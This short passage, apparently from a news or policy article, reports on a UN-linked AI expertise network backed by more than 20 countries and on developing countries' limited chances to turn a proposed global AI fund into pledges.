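A network for sharing expertise is further along, with more than 20 countries, including China, having nominated centres for it, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Fudan University in Shanghai announced that the network was established in Geneva the day before the Dialogue opened, Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage* reports. The network's usefulness will depend on whether the centres train people to test models or mostly to use them.

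Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more Dialogue, in May 2027, so developing countries may have only one more chance at a Dialogue to turn the request for a fund into pledges.
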